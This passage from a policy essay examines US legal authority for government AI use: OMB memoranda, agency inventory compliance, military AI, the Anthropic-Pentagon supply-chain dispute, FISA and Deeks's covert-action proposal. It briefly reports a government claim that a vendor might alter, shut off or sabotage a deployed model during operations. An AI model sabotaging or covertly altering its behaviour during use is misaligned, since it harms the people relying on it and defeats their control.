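| Unlawful arrest | Osorio's suit (Kentucky facial recognition) | One man in the case | Suit continues | Not stopped |
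| State notice and comment | *Ledgerwood* (Arkansas care hours) | Thousands in the program | Plaintiffs won | About 2 years and 4 months |
| Duty to decide each case | *Velesaca v. Decker* (immigration detention) | People arrested by ICE's New York office | Temporary order for plaintiffs | Almost 3 years |
| Free speech, equal protection, authority | Humanities grants | More than 1,400 grants | Plaintiffs won | About a year |
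| Authority and reasons | Common Cause's suit (voter lists) | Voters in at least 18 states | Plaintiffs won | More than a year |
| Authority and reasons | *Illinois v. DHS* (Mobile Fortify) | More than 100,000 scans | Dismissed for lack of standing | Not stopped |

The plaintiffs won, or at least had an important claim survive, in every case in the table except *Loomis* and *Illinois v. DHS*. Only the judges in the humanities and voter-list cases held that the government lacked authority for what it had done, and neither held that an agency needs a statute that names its software.

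Plaintiffs have seldom argued that an agency lacked authority to use an algorithm, partly because its authority over the underlying decision was usually obvious. Idaho could set care budgets, Houston could evaluate teachers, and Michigan could pursue fraud. A lawyer who can show that a formula used bad data or that nobody read a claimant's answer has little reason to argue about whether the legislature contemplated automated decisions. Winning on due process also gives clients what they most want, usually their care or money back.

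A ruling on authority can help the public at large more than a ruling on procedure. After *Ledgerwood*, Arkansas could try again with a better notice, and after *K.W.*, Idaho could build a new formula. But the Justice Department can't fix its voter-list program with a better explanation. If Sooknanan's ruling survives any appeal, the department will need a new statute or a much narrower program.

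Like Calo and Citron's examples, these cases are not a fair sample of government algorithms, because they became known through lawsuits. Hardly any of the plaintiffs were challenging software that had selected them for investigation without their knowledge, which is the use that worries O'Keefe most.

Much of the delay came before the *Velesaca* plaintiffs sued. ICE had altered its program in 2017 without announcing it, and the New York Civil Liberties Union had to go to court to get the figures that proved it had done so. Hellerstein ordered ICE to change its practice about a month after the plaintiffs sued.

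## Whether OMB's rules do the work of a statute

Lawsuits over an AI system usually come only after it has harmed someone. OMB wrote the main federal rules that apply before an agency deploys a system, partly because the two AI statutes required it to. In 2024, under Biden, it issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, known as M-24-10, and replaced it in April 2025 under Trump with M-25-21, in which Vought told agencies to adopt AI faster. Someone who thinks Congress needn't act could argue that M-25-21 already imposes the conditions a general statute would.

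### The conditions in M-25-21

M-25-21's strictest rules apply only to high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision or action. These include decisions that affect privacy, health, infrastructure, or access to housing, jobs or government services. A system can qualify even if an official oversees the decision. The home-care score in the widower's case would clearly be high-impact, because it was the agency's only reason for refusing him. A chatbot that drafts his caseworker's letters probably would not be. An output that an official weighs along with other evidence is harder to classify, though the word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one principal basis.

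OMB also listed 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include facial recognition and crime forecasting by law enforcement, risk assessments of foreigners who want to enter or stay in the country, decisions about benefits, fraud detection, medical diagnosis and federal hiring. The list covers much of what O'Keefe wants Congress to control, as well as benefit decisions. An agency official can decide that a listed use isn't high-impact but must give written notice to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision.

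For each high-impact use, an agency must do seven things:

1. Test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review, and which the official who accepts the risk must sign.
3. Monitor the system for poor performance and possible violations of privacy or civil rights law.
4. Train the people who operate it.
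5. Ensure suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they were doing all this. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it.

This rule is demanding on paper, and in one respect it reaches further than the APA because it doesn't depend on final agency action. An agency is supposed to test a model that identifies criminal suspects even if no suspect could sue over it.

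### What the Trump administration kept and cut

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared M-24-10 with M-25-21 and were surprised by how much had survived. Friedler worked on M-24-10 in the Biden White House, so she isn't a neutral judge, but the texts support this finding. M-25-21 is about a third shorter and merges "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, but it keeps the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the inventories and the duty to stop using systems that don't comply.

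| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can decide that a presumed use isn't covered | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment, with a report to OMB within 30 days | An agency official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing; OMB can ask to see the decision |
| Notice to people | Agencies must tell people when use of AI leads to a decision against them | No such duty |
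| Choosing a human instead | Required where practicable, except in areas such as fraud and criminal investigation | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Discrimination | Agencies must look for unequal performance across groups and reduce harmful bias | Agencies must watch for violations of civil rights law |
| Pilots | Encouraged as a last stage of testing, with safeguards | Exempt from the seven practices, on conditions |
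| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

The end of the notice requirement matters most to people who want to challenge a decision. Under M-24-10, an agency that denied the widower's claim because of a model would have had to tell him so and explain how to contact the agency. Under M-25-21 he should still get a human review where appropriate, but he might never learn that a model had scored him. Some of the Medicaid recipients in Idaho and Arkansas won early rulings because their states' letters hadn't explained the cuts.

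Friedler and Selbst find other changes harder to interpret. When agencies couldn't measure AI's benefits, M-24-10 told them to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. M-25-21 asks agencies to compare the benefits with existing processes. OMB may only have been shortening the text. The cuts on discrimination look deliberate, because the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear. President Trump has also ordered the government to stop recognizing disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. Friedler and Selbst consider that theory much more important for algorithms than intentional discrimination.

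### Exceptions

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular system by finding in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The Biden administration's memorandum set the same test, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin 2026) calls the current standard more permissive.

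The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify it every year and publish a summary, but OMB doesn't have to approve the waiver. The officer who can waive the safeguards must also "champion" the agency's AI goals. In Canada's federal government, Friedler and Selbst explain, officials fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score, and the riskiest systems need approval from the Treasury Board, Canada's equivalent of OMB.

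M-25-21 added the exemption for pilots. A pilot must be of "limited scale and duration", and the chief AI officer must certify it. People must be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency must still follow the seven practices where practicable. OMB didn't set a maximum number of people or months, so a pilot could affect thousands of people before anyone completes an impact assessment.

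M-25-21 doesn't cover AI used as a component of a national security system. These systems are a statutory category of military and intelligence information systems, and they fall under Defense Department policy and other rules. Intelligence agencies must appoint chief AI officers but don't have to follow the seven practices. The Defense Department has to follow them for AI outside its national security systems, but it is exempt from the inventory, so outsiders can't easily check whether it complies.

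The last limit is in a footnote, where OMB wrote that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". So the widower couldn't win just by proving that the agency had skipped a required test. He could still cite the skipped test as evidence that the agency hadn't thought carefully about its model, much as Illinois and Chicago cited Homeland Security's abandoned directive on facial recognition. But a judge hearing his APA suit could decide that the agency's reasons were good enough without the test.

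### No question about legal authority

M-25-21 doesn't require an agency to identify the law that lets it use AI for a particular purpose. The impact assessment has to cover the system's purpose and expected benefits, data, potential effects, costs, reassessment schedule, internal review and acceptance of risk, but not the legal authority for using it. The Biden administration's version of the assessment didn't have to cover legal authority either.

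The inventory has the same gap. OMB's instructions for 2025 list 32 possible fields, including the problem the AI is meant to solve, the vendor and the demographic variables the model uses. None is for statutory authority. One field records whether the system has an "Authorization to Operate", but that is an internal approval, mainly about security, to run an information system.

Some parts of M-25-21 make it more likely that a lawyer will look at an AI system. Chief AI officers must work with other officials to ensure that the agency's AI complies with the law, and large agencies must include legal counsel on their AI governance boards. A careful lawyer would ask which statute authorizes the program. But the agency doesn't have to record or publish the answer, so neither Congress nor a potential plaintiff can tell whether anyone asked.

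If agencies had to fill in a field for legal authority, a lawyer could complete most entries in a few minutes by citing the program's organic statute. The entry would be more informative for a system like Mobile Fortify, which Illinois and Chicago argue no statute covers. An agency could build an AI system with as little statutory authority as the Justice Department's voter-list program and still comply with M-25-21.

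An OMB memorandum can't give an agency power that Congress hasn't granted. If the FBI lacks authority to screen everyone's records for signs of crime, testing the system beforehand won't make the screening lawful.

### After the April 2026 deadline

DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, about three months late. Most of its high-impact entries now described safeguards, but FedScoop found that the department had removed information from others. CBP reclassified an identity tool for travelers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and erased the risk information it had already filled in. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called this possibly the most troubling entry.

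ICE changed the status of a license plate tracking tool back to "pilot" ten months after putting it into operation, a change that could exempt the tool from the seven practices. It then deleted every entry about the tool's safeguards, all of which had read "in progress". ICE may have scaled the tool back to a real pilot, but it didn't explain the change. If an agency can get more time by relabeling a working system, the duty to stop noncompliant use is much weaker.

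Some of the changes made the inventory more accurate. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact, but it listed the appeal process as not applicable, which is odd because Bowman thinks the tool could lead to someone being stopped from flying. ICE described in detail the risks of a translation tool that officers use in immigration interviews. It also disclosed that the tool had been running since June 2025, so the inventory had listed it as not yet deployed for months after officers started using it. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE haven't met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

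The Small Business Administration (SBA) is much smaller and has done worse on the basics. It published its first inventory in March 2026, two months late. In September its inspector general reported that the agency had no complete AI strategy and no process for identifying high-impact uses, and that its AI governance board had never met, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). OMB had told large agencies to convene their boards by July 2025.

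The inspector general also found that the inventory omitted a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, with good reason, since OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes detecting fraud against government services. Its pilot status wouldn't excuse the omission, because OMB's instructions require agencies to list pilots. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

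The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the government, took a more considered position that could exempt many more systems. In August 2026 its director, Scott Kupor, advised agencies that AI for writing job announcements, evaluating applicants and checking files before an offer usually isn't high-impact. Federal hiring is on OMB's list, but OPM argued that an AI output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said agencies had been "overly cautious", according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

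OPM's argument is reasonable but incomplete. OMB's definition depends on how much the decision relies on the output, and an official who works through the whole file has their own reasons for the decision. But a summary that calls an applicant weak can influence how the official reads the rest of the file. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that a tool that assesses and recommends candidates will logically have a big effect on hiring, whoever signs the decision. He approved of OPM giving agencies clear instructions but worried that many agencies now treat any tool that doesn't make the final decision as low-risk.

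The reading also assumes that officials have time for an independent review. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called keeping a human in the loop "untenable", was talking about AI agents, not hiring, but the staff cuts he blamed affect any review. A hiring office might decide in January that its screening tool isn't high-impact because a specialist checks every file, then lose half its specialists by June. The same tool may then be the principal basis for most rejections. M-25-21 lets the chief AI officer reconsider the decision at any time, but doesn't require this when staff leave.

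Poor compliance began before the Trump administration. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could confirm that agencies had carried out fewer than 40 percent of the actions required by earlier AI laws and orders, and that found nearly half of agencies hadn't published their required inventories. Some of those requirements came from Congress, so putting OMB's rules in a statute wouldn't by itself make agencies comply. A statute could give courts or inspectors general more power to enforce the rules, if Congress wrote it that way.

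### Rules written into contracts

OMB also controls AI through what agencies buy. M-25-22, issued on the same day as M-25-21, requires contracts for high-impact systems to ensure compliance with the seven practices. This gives an agency some leverage over a vendor that won't cooperate with testing.

In December 2025 OMB added a memo, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), to carry out an executive order against "woke AI". It covers large language models that agencies buy, except in national security systems. The models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into their outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

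Agencies must collect at least the vendor's policy on acceptable uses, a summary of the model and its risks, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. They can also ask for more, such as the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers. A vendor that refuses to fix a violation can lose its contract. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies must change only "to the extent practicable".

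GSA then first drafted a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that applied to AI contracts in general. Companies objected, and in June GSA narrowed the clause to contracts where a language model processes government data, according to the law firm PilieroMazza (2026). *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, described substantial duties on data protection and intellectual property.

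GSA issued the clause around the end of September 2026 as a "deviation", which let it take effect while the formal rulemaking continued. It became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA had removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", which relieved several people who had commented on the drafts. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant.

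These purchasing rules cover product quality and the safety of government data. They would help an agency that discovers its vendor is training commercial models on case files. But a vendor could satisfy every term while the agency used its model for something Congress had never allowed. The rules also give the White House a say in how government AI answers political questions. O'Keefe thinks Congress should review choices of this kind for powerful systems. A president who defines "ideological" narrowly might do little harm, but M-26-04 does not require a later president to use the same definition.

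### Speed and the change of administration

The best argument for leaving this to OMB is that policy, unlike statutes, can keep up with technology. President Trump ordered a new memorandum on January 23, 2025, and OMB issued it 70 days later. GSA took about seven months to go from a first public draft to a binding clause. In that time it held two rounds of public comment and dropped requirements that contractors called unworkable. Congress has moved more slowly even on its small consumer product safety pilot. In the White House (2025) announcement of the new policies, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed the government's slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing.

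Friedler and Selbst add that the government would need documents like OMB's memoranda under any law. Agencies use AI to detect invasive bullfrogs and to estimate veterans' suicide risk, and Congress couldn't sensibly write separate instructions for each use. The memoranda are specific enough for an agency to follow and general enough to cover both.

However, OMB moves quickly only when the president wants it to, and M-24-10 came years after Congress's deadline. The 70-day rewrite also shows how easily a president can remove a safeguard. M-24-10 had gone through public comment, and OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) responded to 208 submissions. Friedler and Selbst suspect that officials kept much of M-24-10's text partly to avoid repeating that work. Even so, the rewrite dropped the duty to notify people and the right to choose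 a human instead of AI about four months after agencies' deadline to comply with them.

M-24-10 had required agencies to have safeguards in place by December 1, 2024, or stop using the AI, though it allowed extensions of up to a year. The rewrite, M-25-21, also moved the deadline to April 2026, so a system that failed the first deadline could have kept running for another 16 months. DHS took three months more to report on its safeguards.

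Some of the continuity came from Congress. Friedler and Selbst point out that the 2022 act required OMB to draw on principles from Trump's first term, and that the 2020 act required it to address civil rights, so the new administration couldn't drop the subject. A statute also requires the inventories. No statute required agencies to stop using systems that didn't comply, but the Trump administration kept that duty. So a safeguard can survive a change of administration without a statute if the new officials agree with it.

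M-25-21 constrains the agencies, but it is a weak safeguard if a president wants to use AI against political opponents. The president can have OMB rewrite it without asking Congress or waiting for a court.

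## Military and intelligence uses

OMB's memoranda do even less to limit military and intelligence uses, because they don't cover national security systems. Presidents also claim their own constitutional power in these fields. The Social Security Administration's authority has to come from a statute, but a president can argue that, as commander in chief under the Constitution, he doesn't need Congress's permission to choose how troops fight.

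The president's power as commander in chief has limits. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman when he seized the steel mills during the Korean War. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to declare war, fund the armed forces and make rules for them. Whether a president needs a statute to deploy a military AI system therefore depends on what the system does and whether Congress has already legislated on that use.

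Courts rarely get to decide whether the executive branch needs explicit authorization from Congress to use AI for military or intelligence purposes. People whom a secret program affects usually don't know about it, and the government can refuse to produce evidence that would reveal state secrets. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who sued couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to. The Administrative Procedure Act gives challengers little help, since it excludes military authority exercised in the field in wartime from judicial review and exempts military and foreign affairs functions from notice-and-comment rulemaking. The major questions doctrine may not apply abroad.

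Secrecy also keeps Congress from finding mistakes. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* cites the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin incident, which the Johnson administration misrepresented to Congress, as an example of how secrecy can lead to worse policy and help officials hide their errors.

### Directive 3000.09 and the defense authorization acts

The Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it adopted in 2012 and revised in 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but senior officials must approve most new ones before development and again before troops use them. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

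Commanders and operators must also "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Patel (2025) objects in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* that the directive doesn't explain what "appropriate" means or who decides. Some vagueness makes sense, because a system that shoots down incoming missiles leaves less time for human judgment than one that looks for individual fighters in a city. But the department wrote this standard, applies it and can change it without asking Congress.

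Congress has mostly asked the Defense Department for information. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to tell Congress when it changes its policy on autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. It also declares that AI should not weaken the principle that people must carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In these provisions, as in the AI statutes of 2020 and 2022, Congress assumes that the government may use AI.

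The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 was still a bill in early December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, includes standards for autonomous systems that defend against small drones, autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, and a pilot program on automated tools for protecting AI systems' data. A Senate committee had approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to use the act to make the Defense Department meet its safety, ethical and legal obligations.

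Intelligence agencies also work mostly under executive policy. An October 2024 presidential memorandum required agencies to list their high-impact national security AI every year but didn't require them to publish the lists. Patel suggests that Congress could require unclassified summaries.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Some limits on military AI have come from contracts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass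 surveillance of Americans.

In fall 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. Under such a provision the law is the only limit, and in practice the government's own lawyers usually decide what the law allows.

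Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also believed that AI had changed surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

The department thought elected officials should decide how to use a tool when Congress hasn't forbidden the use. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after review, so Anthropic was asking for more than either the law or the department's own policy required. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department.

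Neither the Pentagon's position nor Anthropic's gives Congress much of a role. An "any lawful use" clause protects only as much as the statutes behind it, and few statutes deal with military AI. A company's terms may be stricter, but voters can't remove its executives and the Pentagon can find another supplier. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. In 2010, Congress had created the power to exclude risky suppliers from sensitive defense systems, out of concern that adversaries might sabotage those systems. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3.

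Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to restrict the military beyond what the law required, had asked for an approval role in operations and had become hostile in the press. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. A commander would have reason to worry about that. Michael also warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation, but the company showed that it couldn't access or change a model after delivering it. The government then argued that Anthropic could sabotage a future version.

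### Conflicting rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two procurement statutes.

| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute behind the designation | A 2010 defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | On March 26, 2026, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the government | On April 8, the court refused to suspend the designation |
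| Ruling on the merits | On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most claims | On September 25, the court ruled for the government, 2 to 1 |
| Next step | The government had appealed the March injunction in April | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

Lin ruled that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and violated due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company didn't fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Hegseth had no statutory authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with it. The government's conduct also weakened its claims. The day after the designation, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. According to *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (Alder, 2026),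 Lin noted that the government was still discussing how to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

The D.C. Circuit was much more willing to accept Hegseth's judgment. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May argument, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". On the same problem, Lin had noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

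Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The trade group CCIA (2026), in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, complains that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

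These rulings concern retaliation, fair procedure and the government's power to exclude a supplier, not whether Congress must authorize military AI. If Anthropic had accepted the "any lawful use" clause, neither case would have arisen, and the department could have used Claude for anything existing law allows.

Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim came closest to the question of congressional authorization. The company relied on *Youngstown* to argue that neither a statute nor the Constitution let the president order every agency to drop its products. Judge Lin ruled for the government on this claim. She explained that a president who exceeds a statute doesn't automatically violate the Constitution, and that Anthropic's brief references to procurement laws hadn't shown that he lacked constitutional power. She also wrote that the department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

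### Wiretapping without warrants

Congress has already tried to make itself the only source of authority for one intelligence method, wiretapping. In 1978, after investigators exposed decades of abusive surveillance, it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a secret court to approve wiretaps in the United States for foreign intelligence. Congress also made FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of conducting such surveillance, which in effect prohibited any wiretaps those laws did not authorize.

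In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly let the NSA monitor international calls and emails of people in the United States without orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court when the agency believed that one party had links to al Qaeda. After *The New York Times* disclosed the program in December 2005, the Justice Department argued that Congress had implicitly approved it by authorizing force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. The department added that if the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act still prohibited the program, the act unconstitutionally interfered with the president's powers as commander in chief.

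The argument that authorizing force also authorizes wiretapping is a military version of the view that general authority is enough, because it treats wiretapping as a normal means of fighting a war. Congress weakened this argument by addressing wartime wiretapping in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The act allowed wiretaps without a court order for 15 days after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress expected to vote on anything longer.

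A federal judge in Detroit ruled against the NSA's warrantless surveillance program in 2006. An appeals court threw the case out the next year because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the NSA had monitored them. Officials inside the government had more effect. In March 2004, senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign over one part of the NSA's activities, and Bush agreed to change it. O'Keefe fears AI would remove this kind of check.

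The administration moved the program under the FISA court in January 2007. In 2008, Congress let the NSA target foreigners abroad without individual court orders, even when they communicate with Americans. Patel reports that this surveillance targeted nearly 300,000 people in 2024. Congress also tightened the exclusive-means rule so that only an "express statutory authorization" can create another way to conduct electronic surveillance.

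The exclusive-means rule didn't prevent the program, which ran for more than five years. But it made the program hard to defend once the public learned of it, and Congress then had to decide what to allow. The rule also has a large gap for AI. FISA mainly regulates how the government collects communications, so it would rarely stop an agency from using a new model to search data it had lawfully collected or bought. Much of the surveillance Anthropic was worried about could probably take place without violating FISA.

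### Deeks's covert-action model

Congress chose a weaker rule for covert action, meaning operations in which the United States hides its role in influencing events abroad. The president must find that an operation is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and is important to national security. He must generally tell the intelligence committees before it begins, though in extraordinary circumstances he can limit this notice to eight congressional leaders. The committees can object or try to cut off the money, but they can't veto the operation.

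Congress developed this law after scandals such as the Iran-Contra affair, in which President Reagan approved arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to inform Congress.

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former National Security Council lawyer, wants a law for AI similar to the one governing covert action. *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks 2023) proposes that the president sign an "AI Determination" before an agency uses a high-risk system. The president would have to describe the tool, name the agencies that could use it, and find that it was necessary for national security, lawful and worth the risk. The executive branch would notify the relevant congressional committees soon afterward and keep them informed of major failures and changes.

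The law would cover systems that could start a war or use force on their own, that lead directly to detention or prosecution, or that could seriously damage foreign relations if other countries discovered them. Congress could also ban high-risk AI that is likely to influence American politics or public opinion, such as deepfakes that spread back to the United States. If presidential approval took too long, cabinet officials could approve a system instead.

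Deeks developed the idea in her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. The title refers to hard-to-explain AI inside programs that the public can't see. She also proposes banning AI from nuclear command and control and creating a joint congressional committee on AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University, she was still recommending such a law in 2026, partly because people agree more easily on procedures than on prohibitions.

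Under her plan, the president would approve each system, and Congress would find out but wouldn't have to authorize anything. The plan would still make one person responsible and give government lawyers a reason to review each system. O'Keefe's scheme would go further by requiring an act of Congress.

Patel doubts that the covert-action model fits AI well. A covert operation is a distinct event that a president can describe in a few pages, but an AI system that supports battlefield command may run all the time and influence thousands of decisions. Congress would have to specify which decisions to report. Members might also lack the expertise to judge the reports, and many of them see AI mainly as a way to compete with China.

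Congress now often has to ask how the executive branch uses AI. In late October 2026, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump about his use of AI chatbots. They cited reports that he had spent hours talking to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and had asked how Venezuelans would react to the capture of President Nicolás Maduro.

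*Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Raskin and Garcia also raised a US strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children, and the military's preparations to intercept a misidentified ship. They said the mistake about the ship could have led to war with China. They presented both incidents as examples of AI misuse, but described the chatbot's role in the school strike only as a possibility.

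The letter asked for a closed-door briefing by November 11 on records, vendor contracts, cybersecurity and access to data. It mainly concerned what the White House must preserve and disclose, and didn't argue that the military needed a statute to use AI. Under Deeks's plan, the committees would already have received notice of any high-risk system behind the strike.

### The argument for flexibility

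The executive branch has good reasons to resist asking Congress first in combat. A ship under drone attack can't wait for a vote, and publicly debating how a targeting system works could help an enemy defeat it. Congress has never listed every weapon it expects troops to use when it authorizes a war, but it does pay for those weapons. A Senate spending bill for fiscal 2027 would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for defense and intelligence, including major investments in drones, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. A government lawyer could reasonably cite such spending as evidence that Congress approves of the general direction.

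Vendors' control over how the military uses AI raises a separate problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agrees with Lin that national security can't end judicial review, but argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over its lawful uses. The D.C. Circuit had a similar concern in April, when it didn't want judges managing how the department gets AI during a war in order to prevent a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

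These arguments are strong against letting a vendor or a judge run military operations, but weaker against a statute, because Congress shares the power to govern the armed forces. The worry about delay also depends on the use. A system that defends a ship has seconds to act, but one that searches Americans' records may run for years, which gives Congress time to vote.

Secrecy is also a smaller obstacle than it seems. The intelligence committees already handle classified programs, and Patel points out that the government has published redacted FISA court opinions about surveillance it had long kept secret. Congress could therefore use something like Deeks's procedure for combat abroad and still require intelligence agencies to get its approval before using AI on Americans' data.

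## What happened where explicit authorization is required

Some legislatures have already barred officials from using certain kinds of AI without lawmakers' permission. Virginia, New York, nearly two dozen US cities and counties, Germany and the European Union have each adopted part of the ban O'Keefe proposes, though none has a ban quite like it. Officials in Britain and Australia used systems that no law specifically approved, and judges later had to decide whether existing law was enough.

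### Virginia's ban on police facial recognition

In April 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless a statute "expressly authorized" it. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorization of use by local law-enforcement agencies, etc* (2021), a statute had to mention facial recognition to count as authorization, so a police chief couldn't rely on a general power to investigate crime. Homeland Security could rely on a similar general power to defend its face-scanning app in *Illinois v. DHS*. Virginia departments already using the technology had to stop on July 1, about twelve weeks after the governor approved the bill.

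Virginia lawmakers passed the ban unanimously, according to Security Magazine's *Virginia's bill to ban facial recognition technology*. The head of the Virginia Sheriffs' Association complained that it "freezes" police use of the technology and that earlier versions would have let each locality decide. The ban did not cover the State Police, who could keep using facial recognition without legislative approval, according to *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* (2021), a notice from EPIC, the privacy group that sued over airport body scanners. The act also did not clearly stop local detectives from asking the State Police to run a search for them.

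In Virginia, 54 delegates and 27 senators voted to replace the facial recognition ban on April 27, 2022, less than ten months after it took effect. Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) explains that lawmakers had become worried about public safety. The association, a trade group, thought the ban had passed too quickly during the pandemic, with little review.

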